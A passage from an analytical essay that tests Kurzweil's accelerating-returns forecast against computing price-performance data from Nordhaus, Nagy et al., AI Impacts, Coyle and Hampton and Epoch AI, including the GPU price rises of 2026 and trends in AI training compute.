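| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 1945–2006 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Growth did speed up again, but not steadily. The doubling time lengthened for forty years, then dropped to less than a year, and then lengthened slightly. The slowdown disappears when growth is averaged over longer periods. Nordhaus's average rates give a doubling time of 1.9 years for 1945–1980 and 1.1 years after 1980. Kurzweil's statement that price-performance was doubling every year by 2001 is therefore roughly right. His statement that it doubled every three years up to 1950 is wrong on these data, because almost all the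 growth came after about 1940, when the doubling time was much shorter than three years.

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are clearly statistically significant. The slowdown around 1975 is borderline, and the other changes could be noise. The dates are approximate because Nordhaus allowed the rate to change only once every ten years, at dates he fixed in advance. In the 2002 draft, which used different dates, he found accelerations in 1940 and 1980 and a slowdown in 1960.

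Nordhaus could not explain the slow decades. The change from large computers to microcomputers may have contributed, because it altered the mix of machines in his sample just when the measured rate was changing most. If so, part of the acceleration after 1985 may also come from the change in the sample. Comparing the ends of the period avoids some of this problem. Between 1945–1955 and 1995–2006, the growth rate Nordhaus measured rose by 35 percent, much less than the 86 percent rise in Kurzweil's formula.

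### Testing the shape of the curve

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the shape of the growth curve directly in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, for data storage and transmission as well as computing. They used six data series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had published in 2006. Three measure how much data a given volume can store, how much a cable can carry, and how fast machines calculate. The other three measure the same abilities per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

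All six are frontier series, which keep only the best performance up to each date. Incomplete data is less of a problem for such series, because leaving out a machine that set no record doesn't change them. They also avoid the need to choose representative machines.

Koh and Magee had assumed a constant doubling time. Nagy and colleagues used a more flexible formula:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

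Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and speed of growth. The parameter λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and if λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic and performance reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers also accounted for neighboring records tending to lie on the same side of the trend, because treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

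In all six series λ was statistically significantly below zero, so the researchers could reject a constant doubling time. This is the best statistical evidence for Kurzweil's general point that the growth rate rose. It amounts to fewer than six separate confirmations, though, because the series come in pairs that measure the same ability with and without its cost, and only one of the six measures price-performance. The long time span also makes a constant doubling time easier to reject, since a single break in the 1940s, like the one Nordhaus found, would be enough even if growth had been perfectly exponential ever since.

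The researchers then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and a piecewise exponential that has one kink. A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so they used a score that penalizes each extra parameter. The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, even though it has one more parameter. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six and came third overall.

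But the differences were too small to rank the curves, and Nagy and colleagues wrote that the double exponential might still give the best predictions. They were wary of the best-performing curve because it had an unexplained kink, and there could be another. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat the kinks as technological revolutions.

### Why the forecasts diverge

Curves that are almost indistinguishable in the past can give wildly different forecasts. Take Kurzweil's formula and draw two other curves through its values for 1900, 1950 and 2000: a hyperbola, and a piecewise exponential with a kink in 1950. Between 1900 and 2000, the hyperbola is never more than a factor of 1.8 away from Kurzweil's curve, and the piecewise exponential is never more than about a factor of five away. Real machines of the same period differ by more than that. After 2000 the three curves separate quickly:

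| Curve | Doubling time in 2000 | How it changes | Growth from 2000 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise exponential | 1.6 years | constant | 400,000-fold |
| Double exponential | 1.2 years | shrinks by 1.2 percent a year | 1.1 billion-fold |
| Hyperbola | 1.0 years | shrinks by about ten days a year | 20 quadrillion-fold |

In the hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed number of days each year and reaches zero, in this example in 2039, whereas in the double exponential it shrinks by a fixed percentage and never reaches zero. While the doubling time is a few years long, ten days is about 1.2 percent of it, so no record of old machines is precise enough to distinguish the two curves. Once the doubling time is short, ten days is a much larger share of it, and the curves diverge.

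Infinite performance is physically impossible, so a hyperbola must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainty about those dates too large for any meaningful prediction. They also cautioned that a good fit to past data does not reliably predict the future, and they expected later measurements to decide between the curves. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computing has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, which neither the double exponential nor the hyperbola predicts.

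## Computing prices since 2005 against the prediction

According to Kurzweil's fitted formula, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second by 2023, roughly his estimate of the human brain's capacity. Machines on sale that year fell short of this by a factor of about 25 to 135, depending on what counts as a calculation. The formula also implied that price-performance would be doubling every eleven months by then, but most price series since 2005 give doubling times of two years or more.

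### The 2023 forecast

AMD's RX 7600, one of the best-value graphics cards of 2023, cost $270 and could perform 21.5 trillion operations per second, or 8 × 10^13 per $1,000. The formula gives 1.08 × 10^16 for 2023, 135 times as much.

Part of this gap already existed in 2003. Kurzweil's own notebook computer from that year ran a billion instructions per second and cost $2,000, so $1,000 bought 500 million instructions per second, 1/29 of what the formula gives. Between the notebook and the graphics card, price-performance rose 160,000-fold, which is 17.3 doublings in 20 years, or one every 1.2 years. The formula gives that doubling time for 2003, but predicts that it would shrink to 0.9 years by 2023.

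The comparison is rough because a notebook is a complete computer, while a graphics card needs a computer around it. Their speeds are also measured differently, the notebook's in instructions per second and the card's as a theoretical maximum of arithmetic operations. US consumer prices rose by about two-thirds over the period, so adjusting for inflation would add most of another doubling and cut the 2023 gap to a factor of about 80.

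Kurzweil's switch to counting neural-network operations from 2000 on makes a bigger difference. These networks mostly multiply and add low-precision numbers, which chips can do with much smaller circuits. Kurzweil allows a factor of 100 for the switch. Dividing the 2023 forecast by 100 gives 1.1 × 10^14, only about a third more than the RX 7600 delivers. But the same division puts the 2003 notebook 3.4 times above the curve. With or without this adjustment, price-performance fell by a factor of 4.6 relative to the curve from 2003 to 2023.

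The factor of 100 also looks too high. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, performs 83 trillion ordinary operations per second. Its special circuits for neural networks perform 661 trillion at 8-bit precision, only eight times as many. At that rate, $1,000 buys 4.1 × 10^14 operations per second, 1/26 of what the formula gives.

### Series for particular types of chip

Growth stayed close to the curve for some years after 2000. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) includes the Koh and Magee data that Nagy and colleagues had tested, extended to 2014. In that series, price-performance doubled every 1.2 years between 2000 and 2014, compared with every 1.1 years in Kurzweil's formula. But the series appears to fall off sharply in its last few years, and it seems to cover only conventional processors (CPUs).

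By then graphics chips (GPUs) offered better value. They do many simple calculations at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) used launch prices and theoretical speeds for graphics cards and found a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years. A check against a benchmark site's archived lists of the 50 best-value cards, using the 95th percentile to avoid flukes, gave a doubling time of 3.7 years. AI Impacts warned that it had looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably favor believable results.

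Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They measured CPUs with tests based on real applications, matched the scores to inflation-adjusted launch prices, and let the growth rate change in 2005 and 2015. They date the general slowdown to the mid-2010s, but in their CPU figures it begins in 2005. Until then, engineers had been able to pack in more transistors without using more power. When that stopped, clock speeds stalled.

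The CPU doubling time of 21 years after 2015 is an average of four tests, one of which raises it a great deal. On that test, which measures how fast a machine finishes a single task in decimal arithmetic, computing became more expensive. The average for the other three is just under eight years. The tables also label base-10 logarithms as percentages, so the "14 percent" annual fall in the cost of GPU computing before 2015 is really 28 percent.

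| Series | Chips | Period | Doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Graphics cards | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years | 1.0 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–2022 | 21 years | 1.0 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
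| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | 1.0 years |

Chips for AI have improved faster. Epoch AI, a research organization, found in an earlier hardware report that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same rates for Nvidia's data-center chips of 2007–2025. Operations per dollar doubled every 2.0 years at 16-bit precision and every 2.5 years at 32-bit. Speed alone doubled every 1.4 and 1.7 years, respectively, but launch prices rose almost 15 percent a year. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real doubling times for operations per dollar are slightly shorter.

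The measured rate of progress depends heavily on numerical precision. On chips with few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific work often requires, operations per dollar at that precision doubled only every 14 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticize "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress, because it compares 16-bit operations on older chips with 4-bit operations on newer ones. That comparison makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found, and the number of bits cannot keep shrinking.

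The shortest recent doubling time comes from Epoch AI's data on 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Epoch divided the total computing power sold each quarter by the money spent on it, in constant dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. It counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. Performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then reached about 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

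That burst reflects the change from one generation of chips to the next, not acceleration. Epoch's comparison of two Nvidia chips over a longer period gives the same doubling time of 1.7 years, with the GB300 of 2025 being 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016.

Spending $1,000 on the average AI chip bought about 7 × 10^13 eight-bit operations per second in early 2023 and 1.75 × 10^14 at the end of 2025. Kurzweil's formula predicts about 10^17 for the end of 2025, nearly 600 times as much. Even with his full 100-fold allowance for neural networks, the average chip fell short of the prediction by a factor of almost six.

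### The price rises of 2026

In 2026 the price of computing on existing chips rose. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip design from 2022, rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for AI and to rising memory prices, with memory contracts heading for four to five times their price a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, so some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers, which made rentals even scarcer.

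Consumers paid more as well. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the lowest in-stock price of each graphics card in ten countries. By late October, cards cost 35 percent more than three months earlier. The same money therefore bought about 26 percent less computing, a loss of nine months' progress at the rate Epoch measured for AI chips.

Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, reports that graphics board shipments fell too, by 9.9 percent from the second quarter to the third, when they usually rise by 13.6 percent. He expects that some manufacturers may also limit the memory in new cards.

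In Kurzweil's model, more money for computing always speeds up progress. In 2026, spending by AI companies slowed progress at first by driving up the price of memory. Higher prices may pay for new factories that eventually make memory cheaper, so one year of shortage is weak evidence about the long-run trend.

### The case for a frontier series

Defenders of Kurzweil's curve argue that tests based on one type of chip are unfair because each paradigm levels off. They accept only a frontier series that spans several paradigms.

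Adding one machine to the earlier comparison shows that they have a point. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who publishes updated versions of Kurzweil's chart, chose Nvidia's Titan X graphics card for 2016. It performed 11 trillion operations per second and cost $1,200.

| Machine | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall | Doubling time since previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
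| Notebook, 2003 | 5 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^10 | 29-fold | |
| Titan X, 2016 | 9.2 × 10^12 | 6.5 × 10^13 | 7-fold | 0.9 years |
| RX 7600, 2023 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 135-fold | 2.2 years |

The move from CPUs to graphics chips brought price-performance much closer to the curve, a gain that would not appear in a CPU series. Some of that gain is available only to programs that can split their work into many parallel pieces. After the move, the doubling time went back up to 2.2 years, about the same as in the GPU series. Computing would have needed another switch of this kind before 2023 to stay on a double exponential.

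Jurvetson sees custom AI chips as that next switch. One recent version of his chart covers 128 years and a 10^21-fold gain, with an average doubling time of 1.8 years. It leaves out thousands of machines below the frontier, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. That is legitimate in a frontier series, but some of the newest points count 8-bit operations, and the last is a projection for 2026. Jurvetson once described the curve as a double exponential, but with the newer chart he argues that the long-run trend will continue for another 20 years. The chart supports continued growth, but it can't show that the doubling time is shrinking, because the unit of computing changes near the end.

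A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that the doubling time was shrinking. The writer added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart, judged that it was on trend, and estimated by eye that the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years. A shortfall of two powers of ten is easy to miss on a chart that covers about twenty. The writer expected roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030 if Kurzweil's curve held, and only about tenfold if growth was exponential.

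One reader asked how well an earlier fit of the model would have predicted later data. Others saw no theoretical reason for a double exponential and pointed out that transistors cannot shrink much further. The writer replied that mass production could make chips cheaper even if they did not get much faster. Another reader objected to comparing different kinds of operations and gave the 8-bit figure for the RTX 4090.

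The data since then fit the slower forecast better. A thousandfold gain in seven years would mean about a 15-fold gain between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while a tenfold gain in seven years would mean 2.5-fold. Epoch's average rose 2.5-fold. The frontier, which the average doesn't track, hardly moved. The best value in Epoch's data is Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip from 2024, with 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second per $1,000. The RTX 4090 already offered 4.1 × 10^14 in 2022. This comparison leaves out AI chips' larger memory and faster connections to each other, but it also uses an unusually low price for the TPU, the one Google pays its manufacturing partners.

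Kurzweil's 2024 data give no better support for acceleration. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, an interview about his price-performance chart for 1939–2023, he says a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second at the start and 130 billion at the end. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years on average. He describes the line as roughly straight, which implies that the doubling time stayed roughly constant, though the two endpoints alone cannot show this.

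His final machine also falls short of his old formula. It performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000, which is 1/83 of the formula's value for 2023. In a 2024 TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he added a newer Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which is still only 1/46 of the formula's value for 2024.

### Total computing and AI capability

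Total AI computing has grown much faster than price-performance because companies are also spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold. The computing used to train leading language models has grown even faster, fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold. Dividing the growth in training computing by the growth in costs gives a price-performance gain of about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.49-fold that Epoch measured directly.

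This spending boom is a test of Kurzweil's explanation for acceleration. In Epoch's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. If the growth rate of price-performance rose in proportion to resources, as in his model, a 16-fold increase would cut a doubling time of 1.7 years to less than six weeks, but the doubling time has not fallen nearly that far. The test is imperfect because buying chips is different from paying for research on better ones, and new designs take years to reach the market.

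In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than before. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the longest tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This acceleration does not test Kurzweil's claim about computing, because a model can handle longer tasks when its developers spend more on training, find better algorithms or collect better data, even if the price of a calculation stays the same.

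The price of using AI can also fall much faster than the price of computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. If chips became 1.49 times as cost-effective each year, other causes, such as better algorithms, account for the remaining factor of about three to seven.
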